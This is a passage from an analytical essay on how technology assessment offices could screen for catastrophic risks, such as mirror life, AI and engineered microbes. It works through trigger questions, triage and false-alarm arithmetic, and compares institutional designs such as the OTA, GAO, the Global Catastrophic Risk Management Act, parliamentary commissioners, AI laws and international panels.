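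The time limit also affected a better-founded warning. The physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote to the workshop about military uses, including new biological agents, autonomous fighting vehicles and tiny armed robots, and expected most military applications within 10 to 20 years. He wanted a ban on robotic weapons and a way to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty. The experts' summary mentions his argument for limiting dangerous uses in advance, but says that no marked effect on security was likely within three to five years. At least one of Altmann's subjects has since become ordinary assessment work, as TAB has studied autonomous weapons for the Bundestag.

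### Mirror life

A five-year limit would exclude mirror life too. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and the scientists who warned about the risk thought it would probably take at least a decade.

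In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or break it down. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. If it could also find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody create such an organism unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

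Official bodies took up the warning in 2025 and 2026, generally with caution. UNESCO's bioethics committee, for example, recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. This quick response was possible partly because few laboratories had invested much in that goal. The Collingridge dilemma usually makes such early action difficult.

The danger of mirror life is also the kind Sandberg expects people to foresee, because it follows from the technology's defining feature. Yet the people who foresaw it were those with the knowledge to build mirror cells. An assessor who asked a biologist what would eat such cells could have got a worrying answer, but only if somebody had first suggested studying them. The offices had little reason to study something so far from any product, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure on their part. They can still make themselves easy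 for worried scientists to reach, and POST's practice of inviting contributions from researchers is a start.

### AI and people who intend harm

Evidence on how assessment offices have handled AI is limited. TAB published a background paper on ChatGPT and similar language models in 2023. GAO's 2025 assessment of generative AI covered the technology's energy and water use, and grouped the risks to people under five headings: unsafe systems, poor data privacy, cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO added that firm statements were difficult to make because the technology changes quickly and developers do not disclose some key technical information. An assessor could include loss of control under "unsafe systems", but the heading alone does not require anyone to consider mass death.

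Two reports are too few to judge the offices by. They provide no evidence about what the European Parliament's assessment panel (STOA), the Rathenau Instituut or POST have published on the subject, so critics can't yet cite AI as evidence that assessors ignore catastrophes. The Karlsruhe review of AI risk papers came from an assessment institute, but it examined other people's arguments.

There is better evidence of a gap over deliberate misuse. Gazos, Madeira and colleagues (2024), in *New and emerging perspectives for technology assessment*, introduced a special issue of TATuP on the use of technology by extremists and terrorists. They wrote that researchers in the field had "rarely" studied how people might deliberately use a technology to undermine civil security, and that those who did usually looked at technologies with both military and civilian uses. This is the judgement of five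 ITAS researchers who know the field well, but they did not count reports.

They explain that the field's methods are poorly suited to anticipating harmful uses. An assessor can learn how a company will use a new sensor by interviewing the company or inviting its engineers to a workshop, but terrorists won't take part in either. Criminal records can show what past offenders did with the technology of their day, but they are a poor guide to what others will do with new technology. Harmful uses also tend to emerge late. The US military wanted a way for its personnel to communicate anonymously online, and the resulting Tor network later made the hidden websites of the darknet possible. Treating every invention as suspect would not help, because nearly everything can serve some bad purpose.

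Gazos and colleagues have tried to avoid this problem. They surveyed experts in two rounds about which technologies extremists might use, then chose some for closer study according to what each could do and how easy it was to get. They included machine learning because it could help with translation, propaganda and faked videos. Later workshops covered AI and virtual worlds in more detail. The researchers concluded that individual projects cannot keep up with such a subject, and that it needs continuous monitoring by many observers. In the same issue, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Don Rassler proposed judging a technology's appeal to terrorists partly by how far it has spread and how easily ordinary people can use it.

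Most of this concerns radicalisation and terrorist attacks, which are far below the scale of a global catastrophe. The gap still matters for catastrophes, because a safety argument that covers only accidents can fail completely when somebody is trying to cause the disaster. In 1979 the OTA tried to estimate the effects of a small terrorist bomb in a large city, but gave up because research on military weapons did not show how such a bomb would behave among buildings. An office can at least report a failed attempt like this, so that the next team knows what research is missing.

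### How far so few cases can go

These examples are a poor sample of what offices normally do. Only the OTA's study and GAO's review came from assessment offices, and both were American and about nuclear war. A health department ran the Brussels workshop, and two academies produced the British study. The cases are also well known because the danger was already famous or a prominent group publicised it. If an analyst briefly considered a catastrophe and sensibly dropped it, or never thought of it, there would be no record to find.

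Although it is only one case, the OTA's study shows that an assessment office can write usefully about a possible collapse of civilisation. It also shows that an office can look for the worst outcome and still miss it, as the study missed the effects of smoke. But the OTA had the support of a Senate committee, help from the Defense Department and the CIA, and several outside contractors. It would be rash to expect a comparable study from one POST fellow in 13 weeks.

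To find out what routine assessment misses, a researcher would have to draw past reports at random from the offices' archives. If none of 60 reports drawn from a large archive such as TAB's considered a catastrophic outcome, the share of all reports in that archive that did so would probably be below 5 per cent, since a 5 per cent share would produce that result only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046). Even then, most of the omissions might be justified. The researcher would have to ask specialists, without showing them the reports, which of the 60 technologies warranted a check for catastrophic risk, and then see how many of those had received one.

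## How a screening step for catastrophic risk would work

An office could start screening for catastrophic risk without waiting for a study of its archives. Each assessment would include a short first check to decide which technologies need a full analysis of catastrophic risk. The office could not do a full analysis of every technology, because thorough testing is slow even for ordinary hazards. *Indizien und Indikatoren zur Umsetzung des Vorsorgeprinzips* (von Gleich, Pade and Wigger, 2013) cites a 2009 estimate that thoroughly testing all existing nanomaterials would take 34 to 53 years.

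In the screening step, an assessment office would ask trigger questions, triage the answers, do a fuller analysis or make a referral, publish the result and set a date to look again. Researchers have proposed most of these parts, but mainly for companies and regulators, so the office would have to adapt them.

### Trigger questions

One set of questions comes from AI. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was written to add catastrophes to the voluntary framework for managing AI risks that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2023. It lists factors that could make the consequences for society severe, and suggests that organisations turn them into triage questions. The factors include failures that hit several essential services together, harms that build up across a population, and uses far beyond the intended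 one. An office would need a higher threshold, because the paper's rating scale can count an event as "severe or catastrophic" if it kills a few people.

Arnim von Gleich, who studies technology design at the University of Bremen, starts from the properties of the technology itself. *Steps Towards a Precautionary Risk Governance of SPAGE Technologies Including Gene-Drives* (von Gleich, 2020) examines the "depth of intervention" of gene drives, which are genetic elements designed to spread through a wild population. A technology intervenes deeply if it changes structures that control much else, such as atoms, molecules or genes. A farmer who breeds plants by selection works with visible traits, whereas a genetic engineer changes the genes that produce them. In von Gleich's view, deep interventions tend to be more powerful and to reach further in space and time.

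A substance's reach matters because one that lasts for decades and travels round the world encounters far more conditions than one that stays in a factory, so more of its effects are unknown. CFCs, once used as refrigerants, turned out to destroy ozone more than 10,000 metres up. Screening for persistence could have flagged them before anyone suspected this. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, now applies this reasoning by treating very persistent substances that accumulate in living things as being of very high concern, even if nobody has shown that they do harm.

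An office could combine the two approaches in six questions:

1. Can the technology reproduce, spread or persist without further human effort?
2. If it did harm, would people be unable to recall it, switch it off or repair the damage?
3. Does it change structures that control much else, such as genes or atomic nuclei?
4. Could it fail in several essential services at once?
5. Could small harms from it build up or combine until they affected a whole society?
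6. Could somebody use it for something far more harmful than its intended purpose?

The questions about spreading, recall and control structures are based on von Gleich, and the others are based on Barrett and colleagues. *Is this technology or can it be thrown away?* also proposes reversibility as a criterion for technology assessment. It calls a technology reversible if people can switch it off, dismantle it and, if necessary, replace it.

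The clock change would get six noes. A mirror bacterium would get a yes to the first three questions. Gene-edited wheat would get a yes to the third question and perhaps to no others. Von Gleich's criterion also covers plants that breeders have altered with radiation or chemicals. A yes to the third question alone should therefore not be enough to flag a technology.

The answer to a screening question will often be "don't know". The "hazard trigger algorithm", which Vyvyan Howard and Wim de Jong sketched for the European Commission's 2004 report on nanotechnology, treats every unknown as a yes. They put it together after one brief meeting and left it to an expert committee to decide what value of each property should set off an alarm. To keep grey goo off the list, an office could add Nordmann's test and count "don't know" as a yes only if the technology exists or somebody is funding work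 towards it.

### Triage

If the answer is yes, the worst case deserves a look, and the office should then judge whether anyone could correct the damage in time. Von Gleich and colleagues would ask people to make sure they can still correct a mistake after they act, because they think it unreasonable to demand that people foresee every consequence beforehand. They sort technologies into three levels on that basis. The last column of the table adapts their scheme to an office.

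| What could happen | Precautions they propose | What an office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Very far-reaching effects that people could hardly correct | Intensive research and far-reaching restrictions | Examine the warning closely, then analyse or refer it |
| Serious effects that are limited in space, time or severity, or partly repairable | More research and less exposure, for example through containment | Treat it as an ordinary risk within the study |
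| Effects that people could probably correct quickly | Normal good practice | Record the answers and move on |

Damage can become impossible to correct because many small interventions add up, because a mild intervention hits a fragile system, or because a powerful one upsets a robust system. Someone who looks only at the technology will miss the fragile system. Von Gleich therefore adds a "vulnerability analysis" of whatever the technology would affect, which covers how exposed and sensitive it is and how well it can adapt. This analysis usually has to wait until people know where they would use the technology, which is a good reason to screen the technology more than once.

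Triage should also consider reassuring evidence. Germany's NanoKommission, which brought together ministries, companies, churches and campaigners between 2006 and 2011, listed criteria for reducing concern as well as raising it. A nanoparticle that dissolves readily is less worrying than one that persists. In its first report, the commission linked its criteria to low, medium and high concern, with consequences for each, but it dropped this link from the final report. An office would do well to settle the consequences before it screens anything, because agreement will be harder once the decision affects a particular company's product.

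### Hansson's five steps

Many warnings that reach the top level will be mere possibility arguments. Hansson's procedure for sorting these has five steps. For example, suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that feeds on a toxic industrial solvent and spreads by itself through contaminated ground. A critic warns that it could displace the bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen, and that harvests might fail on several continents.

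The procedure begins with a search for possibilities that count for and against releasing the microbe. It might ruin harvests, but it might also make poisoned land fit for farming, or prevent cancers by protecting drinking water. It might pass its new genes to other bacteria, or die out within a month. If nobody releases it, the solvent might keep spreading. Hansson wants to keep people from considering only the possibilities that someone happened to mention or that support what they already think.

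Next, scientists try to refute each possibility or make it more specific. An office can't run experiments, but it can ask the developer and independent soil biologists for results. Suppose the microbe died within weeks in nine of twelve samples of clean soil. In the other three, all wet clays, it survived and cut the supply of nitrogen by a fifth. These results would refute the possibility that it always dies out and narrow a vague warning about harvests to one about wet clay. The biologists still couldn't tell from these samples how far it would spread in a field.

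The possibilities that survive then go through two symmetry tests. The test of alternative effects asks whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and at least as important. Hansson gives the example of flying robots the size of insects. Armies might attack with them, but might equally use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. In the case of the microbe, the company might reply that removing the solvent could just as well improve harvests. That is plausible on polluted land, but it does not answer the warning about clean clay soils, and better crops on old industrial sites matter less than a famine. (If an opposite effect is only equally important, it cancels the warning without being a reason to go ahead.)

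In the test of alternative causes, the office checks whether the same harm is just as possible without the technology. Hansson points out that almost any useful new technology could create a gap like the "nano divide" some critics feared between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Suppose somebody also fears that the microbe will mutate and cause a human disease. If nothing about the microbe makes this more likely than it is for the bacteria already in the soil, the office can drop the point. The nitrogen warning passes the test because it depends on what this particular microbe does. The test also weakens the company's case, since a microbe that can't spread by itself might clean the soil too.

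The test of alternative effects will eliminate fewer warnings in debates about catastrophes than in ordinary ones. Hardly any benefit is as important as preventing the death of a large share of humanity, so the test can eliminate such a warning only if the technology might also prevent a comparable disaster. The scientific check and the test of alternative causes therefore have to do most of the filtering. Someone must still judge which of two possibilities is more plausible, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do about probabilities.

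The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining warning is. Hansson looks for novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system. The microbe has all three features. Nobody has released anything like it, nobody could collect it again once it had multiplied, and it would live among thousands of other species that affect each other. These features don't make a famine likely, but they are a good reason to examine the warning further.

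Finally, the office asks which choice people could defend in hindsight. It seems fair to judge them by what they could have known at the time, rather than blame them for bad luck. If ministers allowed the release and harvests failed, they would have to explain why they had ignored the results from the three clay soils. If they banned all such microbes and the solvent made people ill, they would have to explain why nobody had tried a safer version. A trial on a sealed site, with a microbe that dies unless the company feeds it, is easier to defend in both cases, though it would be slower and more expensive. POST could set out this comparison without recommending a choice.

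### Referral, report and review date

The office can now either analyse the microbe in full or refer it to a body with more time and expertise. Either way, it should publish something. Barrett and colleagues want developers to report a possible catastrophic risk even if they can say only that it needs more research, and warn them not to ignore a scenario because they can't yet measure it. An office could do this with a short paragraph in each study, giving the answers to the six questions, the main unknowns and the evidence that would change the result. For the microbe, "it survives in some clean soils, and we have asked for a fuller analysis" would be more useful to a legislator than "potentially catastrophic".

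Barrett and colleagues advise developers to repeat the assessment at the next major milestone or after a year, whichever comes first. They also advise naming in advance the events that should prompt an earlier review, such as the failure of a safeguard or an advance that arrives sooner than expected. A company with a few products can review them yearly, but an office that screened 40 technologies a year would have 400 to review after ten years. It could review the flagged ones yearly and reopen the others only after one of the named events. For the microbe, these events might be an application for a field trial or its discovery outside a test site.

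### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that an office screens 40 technologies a year and that 1 in 100 needs a full analysis. Suppose also that the screening flags 90 per cent of the technologies that need one and 15 per cent of the rest.

- Technologies that need a full analysis: 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 a year
- Rightly flagged: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 a year
- Wrongly flagged: 39.6 × 0.15 = 5.94 a year
- Missed: 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04 a year

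The office would flag 6.3 technologies a year, of which only 1 in 17 or 18 would need the full analysis. Once every 25 years, it would miss a technology that needed one. That is much less bad than missing a catastrophe, because most technologies that deserve a full analysis will presumably never cause a catastrophe. Six full analyses a year would be far too many. For comparison, TAB has the resources for about eight studies of any kind a year.

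To reduce the number of full analyses, the office could add a second check, spending a few days on each flagged technology with Hansson's steps and an outside specialist. Suppose this check keeps 90 per cent of the technologies that need a full analysis and 20 per cent of the false alarms. The number of full analyses then falls to about 1.5 a year, but the office misses a technology that needs one every 13 years, because the second check also wrongly rejects some.

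To reduce the misses, two people could answer the trigger questions separately, and a flag from either would be enough to require a full analysis. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 99 per cent of the technologies that need one and wrongly flag about 28 per cent of the rest.

| Procedure | Full analyses a year | Share that are needed | One technology missed every |
|---|---|---|---|
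| One person | 6.3 | 1 in 17 or 18 | 25 years |
| One person, then a second check | 1.5 | about 1 in 5 | 13 years |
| Two people, then a second check | 2.6 | about 1 in 7 | 23 years |

The last of the three arrangements looks best, although it requires a second check about 11 times a year. The real gain would be smaller than it looks, because two colleagues with the same training who have read the same papers will often make the same mistake. Pairing people with different training, such as a biologist and an engineer, would help.

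All these figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that 1 technology in 100 needs a full analysis. If 1 in 20 did, one person working alone would be correct on 1 flag in 4 but would miss a technology that needed a full analysis every five years. An office could get better figures by having specialists do the same kind of blind check that would show what past reports missed.

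### How screening can fail

Staff may tick "no" six times without thinking. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and see checklists as a way to let people across an organisation make routine decisions about risk. This suits an office with dozens of authors, but it also means that no particular person has to think hard about the answers. They recommend checklists less strongly than expert surveys, and advise companies to use several techniques together.

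An office could ask for a one-sentence reason with every answer. Rechecking a sample of cleared technologies would reveal careless reasoning but very few technologies that should have been flagged. Based on the figures for one person working alone, someone who rechecked ten cleared technologies a year would find one that should have been flagged about every 84 years. The office could test staff more quickly by slipping in disguised descriptions of old technologies, such as CFCs as chemists understood them in the 1930s, and seeing whether staff flag them.

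Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem. One person working alone would raise a correct alarm about once every three years, so a POST fellow who stays for 13 weeks will probably never see one. Permanent staff would see many false alarms between correct ones and might stop taking flags seriously. False alarms can also do harm outside the office. Company representatives on the NanoKommission feared that a provisional warning would permanently ruin a material's reputation, even if later tests cleared it. Von Gleich and colleagues, who report this fear, considered it justified. An office could reduce this harm by waiting for the second check before it publishes a flag.

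Readers may also take a clean result as proof of safety. With the same invented figures, about 1 in 840 of the cleared technologies would still need a full analysis. This is an improvement on 1 in 100, but it holds only if staff catch 90 per cent, and nobody can count the dangers that no one has thought of. The European Food Safety Authority wrote in 2018 that an estimate of overall uncertainty can't include such dangers, because nobody can quantify or describe them. Von Gleich objects that leaving them out makes an assessment look too optimistic. The authority is right that these dangers can't be quantified, but an office can still state the limitation in words. It can accurately report that it "found no reason for a full analysis in May 2026" instead of reporting "no catastrophic risk", which claims too much.

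Publishing the answer to the question about misuse could also reveal dangerous details. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing misuses as a group and leaving out any details that an adversary would not find obvious. Sometimes even a flag without details would draw attention to a technology that few people had thought of as a weapon. The office might then have to give the result only to those who can act on it. It should tell readers in advance that it sometimes withholds flags, or they will take a missing flag to mean that the screening found no concern.

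## Which institution should do the work

When an assessment office flags a technology for a full analysis, most proposals would give the job to a unit inside a general office, a government-wide assessment every few years, an independent officer, the developers under legal supervision, or an international panel. The table shows how each would typically work, although individual laws differ.

| Design | Who starts an assessment | What information it can demand | Who pays | Who must respond | What protects it from abolition |
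|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a general office | Committees and members, sometimes the director | Government records, but little from companies | The legislature, year by year | Nobody | Its usefulness to members |
| Periodic government-wide assessment | The law, on a fixed date | Whatever departments will share | A government department | Nobody | A legal deadline |
| Independent officer | The officer | Documents from public bodies, if the law says so | Parliament | The government, if the law says so | A fixed term, and removal only by parliament |
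| Duties on developers | The developer, before or during the work | The developer's own data, which outsiders see in part | Mostly the developer | The developer | Legislation that only a new law can undo |
| International panel | Member governments | Mainly published research | Governments jointly | Nobody | No single government can close it |

### A unit inside a general office

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote about mass death more than once. Its 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released in Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* recounts that members of Congress cited this report in November 2001, six years after the office closed, at a hearing held after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators.

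Two American proposals from 2026 would give Congress more of this kind of help. GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office, created in 2019, does this work now. One proposal, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write the office into law and authorise $13.4 million a year for it. Any committee or member of Congress could ask for help, and the director could start work without a request, under GAO's rules. The office could give classified briefings and hire specialists in AI and biotechnology outside the normal civil service procedure. The commission was still looking for sponsors when it released the draft.

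The other proposal would revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Five members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 October 2026. A board with members from both parties and both chambers would set priorities and approve major assessments (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). Individual members of Congress could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it (FedScoop, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Earlier versions failed. The 2019 version had 51 co-sponsors, the next had 31 and the one after that had 11 (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

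Either office would reach legislators directly, which is the main argument for putting catastrophic risk into ordinary assessment. The revived OTA would have one advantage over GAO, which has a legal right to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see a company's. The 1972 Act gave the OTA's board the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and the board would presumably keep that power because the new bill amends that Act.

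GAO's unit could handle dangerous details better because it could brief members in secret, while the revived OTA would have to publish its completed assessments. OTA would also rely partly on scientists who stay for no more than a year, so it would keep losing people who had just learned the subject. Fourteen days is enough time for a first check of a warning about an engineered pathogen, but far too little for a full analysis.

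Under both proposals, the client is still national and still mostly chooses the topics. The revived office's board would also have to balance its assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable. This protects the minority party, but a member who used a request on a remote catastrophe would have one fewer for something voters had asked about.

The unit's proposed budget is about half the $26 million that Meta alone spent on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Without experts of their own, congressional staff often learn about AI from briefings sponsored by companies that have a stake in it.

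### A government-wide assessment every ten years

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government. The secretary then reports to four congressional committees, first within a year and then every ten years. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and it uses the term existential risk only for human extinction.

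This design deals with the shortage of requests, because the assessment happens whether or not any member asks for it. The report must contain experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones. Under an earlier version of the bill, posted on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, the president would have carried out the assessment with the support of an interagency committee.

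The department gave the research to a centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for it. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) summarises what is known about six hazards. It describes each hazard's worst consequences, its likelihood where an estimate seemed feasible, its causes, and whether the risk would change over the next decade. It also assesses the quality of the evidence.

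| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
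| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more frequent | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on global effects |

Based on these figures, the chance over the Act's 30-year period is about 3 in a million for the asteroid and 1 in 500 for the supervolcano. The most precise figures are for natural hazards, which no technology assessment office would ordinarily study. For technological hazards, the specialists had either ranges so wide that they hardly help or no figure at all. This supports the view that a new institution cannot supply probabilities that nobody knows.

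RAND's summary contains no combined estimate of the total risk, although the Act requires the government to report one. The chapter on methods has a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay the same or fall and the other risks to grow, though they could not tell how much the risk from AI would grow. They named four influences on the risk: technological change, the state of international governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. An office that studies one technology at a time would probably miss the interactions, and Baum and Barrett favour integrated assessment partly for a similar reason.

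RAND recommends that governments make plans when an assessment rests on adequate evidence, but also that they adapt their planning to uncertainty that nobody can resolve. A minister could cite the first recommendation to justify delaying action on AI, or the second to justify acting.

The follow-up has been weak by design. The first official report was due in December 2023, but RAND did not publish the research meant to inform it until 2024. RAND noted that its results did not necessarily reflect the department's views, which leaves ministers free to ignore them. The Act also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident, but it does not require anyone to respond to the assessment's recommendations. None of the four committees that receive the report is a science committee. The next report is due in 2033 under the Act's timetable. RAND's study was too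 early to cover the public warning about mirror life in December 2024 or the AI agent incidents of 2026.

Another drawback of leaving the work to the executive is that the departments that help to assess nuclear war also make nuclear policy. In 1975 a congressional office, the OTA, had to correct the defence department's figures. The 2022 Act gives no congressional office a similar role.

### An independent officer

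An officer who reports to parliament could do that checking. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. New Zealand already has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who serves a five-year term, chooses what to investigate, can require information and reports to parliament. The government cannot dismiss the commissioner on its own, but it does not have to follow the commissioner's advice.

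A commissioner for extreme risks could study engineered pathogens without waiting for a member to raise them, and could return to the subject two years later. This freedom would be useful for dangers that voters rarely think about. Boyd and Wilson also want national risk assessments to include global catastrophes, look further ahead and consult more widely. The commissioner could check each assessment and publish what the government had left out.

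In Britain, a House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that the government appoint a chief risk officer to lead a new office for preparedness and resilience. The government created a head of resilience instead. A chief risk officer's job would differ from a commissioner's. She would work inside government, so she could see secret intelligence about a weapons programme and raise it with ministers the same day. But she could not easily tell the public that ministers had ignored her, and a new prime minister could abolish her post. A commissioner could criticise the government openly but might never see the intelligence.

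Both designs depend heavily on one person's judgement. Cremer and Kemp complain that a small group's values shape the study of catastrophe, and their complaint would apply even more strongly to a commissioner who ranked the risks alone. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring the commissioner to consult the public on priorities and publish the reasons for each choice. The commissioner would also have too few staff to do the science, so universities or government laboratories would do most of the analysis.

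A government can improve its own assessments without creating either post. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, advises officials not to wait for structural changes. Its suggestions include better risk management, better use of futures research and more scientific capacity inside government. These are sensible, but the officials who adopt them could also let them lapse when a more urgent problem arrives.

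### Duties on developers, with outside checks

All three designs so far share a weakness, because the people who know most about a new technology often work for its developers. GAO ran into this problem with generative AI. Another approach is to make developers assess the danger themselves and let outsiders check the result.

The American judge Richard Posner proposed a strict version in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. A federal board would review research projects in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, and could forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Researchers would have to persuade the board before they began, which is close to Price's view of the burden of proof. But the board would have had trouble with Brookhaven's collider, since physicists could not agree on which bound was reassuring enough. Laboratories might also move their work to countries without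 a board.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2017 that risky biological research should carry its own expected cost, for instance through compulsory insurance. Insurance would reduce what Wiener calls underdeterrence, because a laboratory would notice the premium every year. The laboratory could also lower the premium by showing the insurer that its precautions work.

Insurance premiums would be hard to set. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of causing a pandemic that kills 2 million people, an expected loss of 200 deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the annual premium would be $2 billion, which would close the laboratory. On Fouchier's figure of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, it would be $600. Insurers would at least lose money if they guessed too low, unlike most people who estimate catastrophic risks. But compensation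 for 2 million deaths at that rate would be $20 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. The government would have to cover most of it, which would give the insurer less reason to get the price right.

Current AI laws rely more on information than on price or permission. The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The power to demand documents matters most to an assessor, because none of the general offices has a comparable power over companies.

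Several American states have their own laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models, including Illinois's SB 315. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's law counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far lower than the death of a large share of humanity, which is useful because regulators will learn about failures long before anyone could observe a global one.

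A federal law may replace parts of these. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill came out of a package that would also override state laws on how companies build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December the bill's Democratic author was reworking it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

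In September 2026, six AI and technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so no court can make a company keep its promises. It could still produce useful audit reports, but a company under pressure could stop cooperating just when an auditor found something serious.

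These rules address the objection that assessors lack information, and they are the only design in which somebody has to act on the result. But a developer has good reason to judge its own product safe, and an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has some reason to agree. The rules also apply to one company at a time, so they can miss failures that spread between organisations. And they cover only technologies that legislators already worry about, so an AI law would not have led anyone to examine mirror bacteria.

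### International panels

An international panel has less reason than a national office to count only one country's deaths. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists review the published research and governments approve the summary line by line. Approval is slow and probably makes the wording more cautious, but governments cannot easily dispute the findings afterwards.

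The United Nations set up an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and write a yearly report on the evidence, without recommending policies. The panel is much quicker than a ten-year assessment, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which leaves out autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. It also has no right to see a developer's unpublished tests, so it will often know less than a regulator about the most recent systems.

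A panel on one subject cannot compare dangers either. The UN's disaster risk office has tried to take a broader view. With the International Science Council, it commissioned *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review of how institutions govern such risks. The review informed a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic potential. In this modest example, a general body got specialists to explain a subject it did not know well, without needing a new treaty or a permanent staff.

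International panels mostly do not answer Dupuy and Grinbaum's objection, because a minister who does not believe in a catastrophe can ignore a report from an international panel even more easily than one from her own parliament. A national office could help by explaining what the panel's findings mean for its country's laboratories, hospitals and power stations.

### How offices close

An office that watches for rare dangers has to last. The OTA lasted 21 years, and its closure is the best evidence of what does and doesn't protect such an office.

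The OTA closed despite the quality of its work and its low cost. In a 1990 survey cited by The New Republic, half the congressional staff who responded called the OTA very useful and none called it "not useful". Its budget peaked at $35 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Congress's budget. Granger Morgan, a former member of its staff, blames a general drive to shrink government and the attention the office drew by criticising missile defence. Duffany quotes a similar view that conservatives resented the office's doubts about some of their ideas.

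A permanent law did not save OTA either. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, but it cut off OTA's funding in the legislative branch spending bill that negotiators settled in July 1995, as Sternberg reported at the time in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. This weakens the case for the Tech FUTURES draft, which relies on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's argument that GAO's unit needs a "stable statutory footing". Even under the draft, Congress would have to approve the unit's funding each year.

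The Flemish Parliament closed its own assessment institute in 2013, so there, as in Washington, the client ended the office. Two closures are too few to show how likely another is, and many European offices have lasted for decades. But both cases suggest that an office with a single client needs that client's continued support to survive. A body for catastrophic risk would be in a worse position than either, because it could work well for 30 years without any visible success.

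Putting the work inside a larger organisation offers some protection, but exposes it to disputes over the organisation's other work. GAO survived 2025, when House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by 40 to 49 per cent, depending on the account. Its head warned that the cut would force it to reduce its investment in science and technology. Its funding stayed roughly flat, though FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees left. In May 2026 a House committee backed another cut, of 25 per cent. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans instead proposed an increase of nearly 6 per cent, to $860 million. The dispute is mainly about GAO's finding that the White House broke budget laws. It has little to do with technology, but GAO's technology assessors could still lose their jobs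 because of it.

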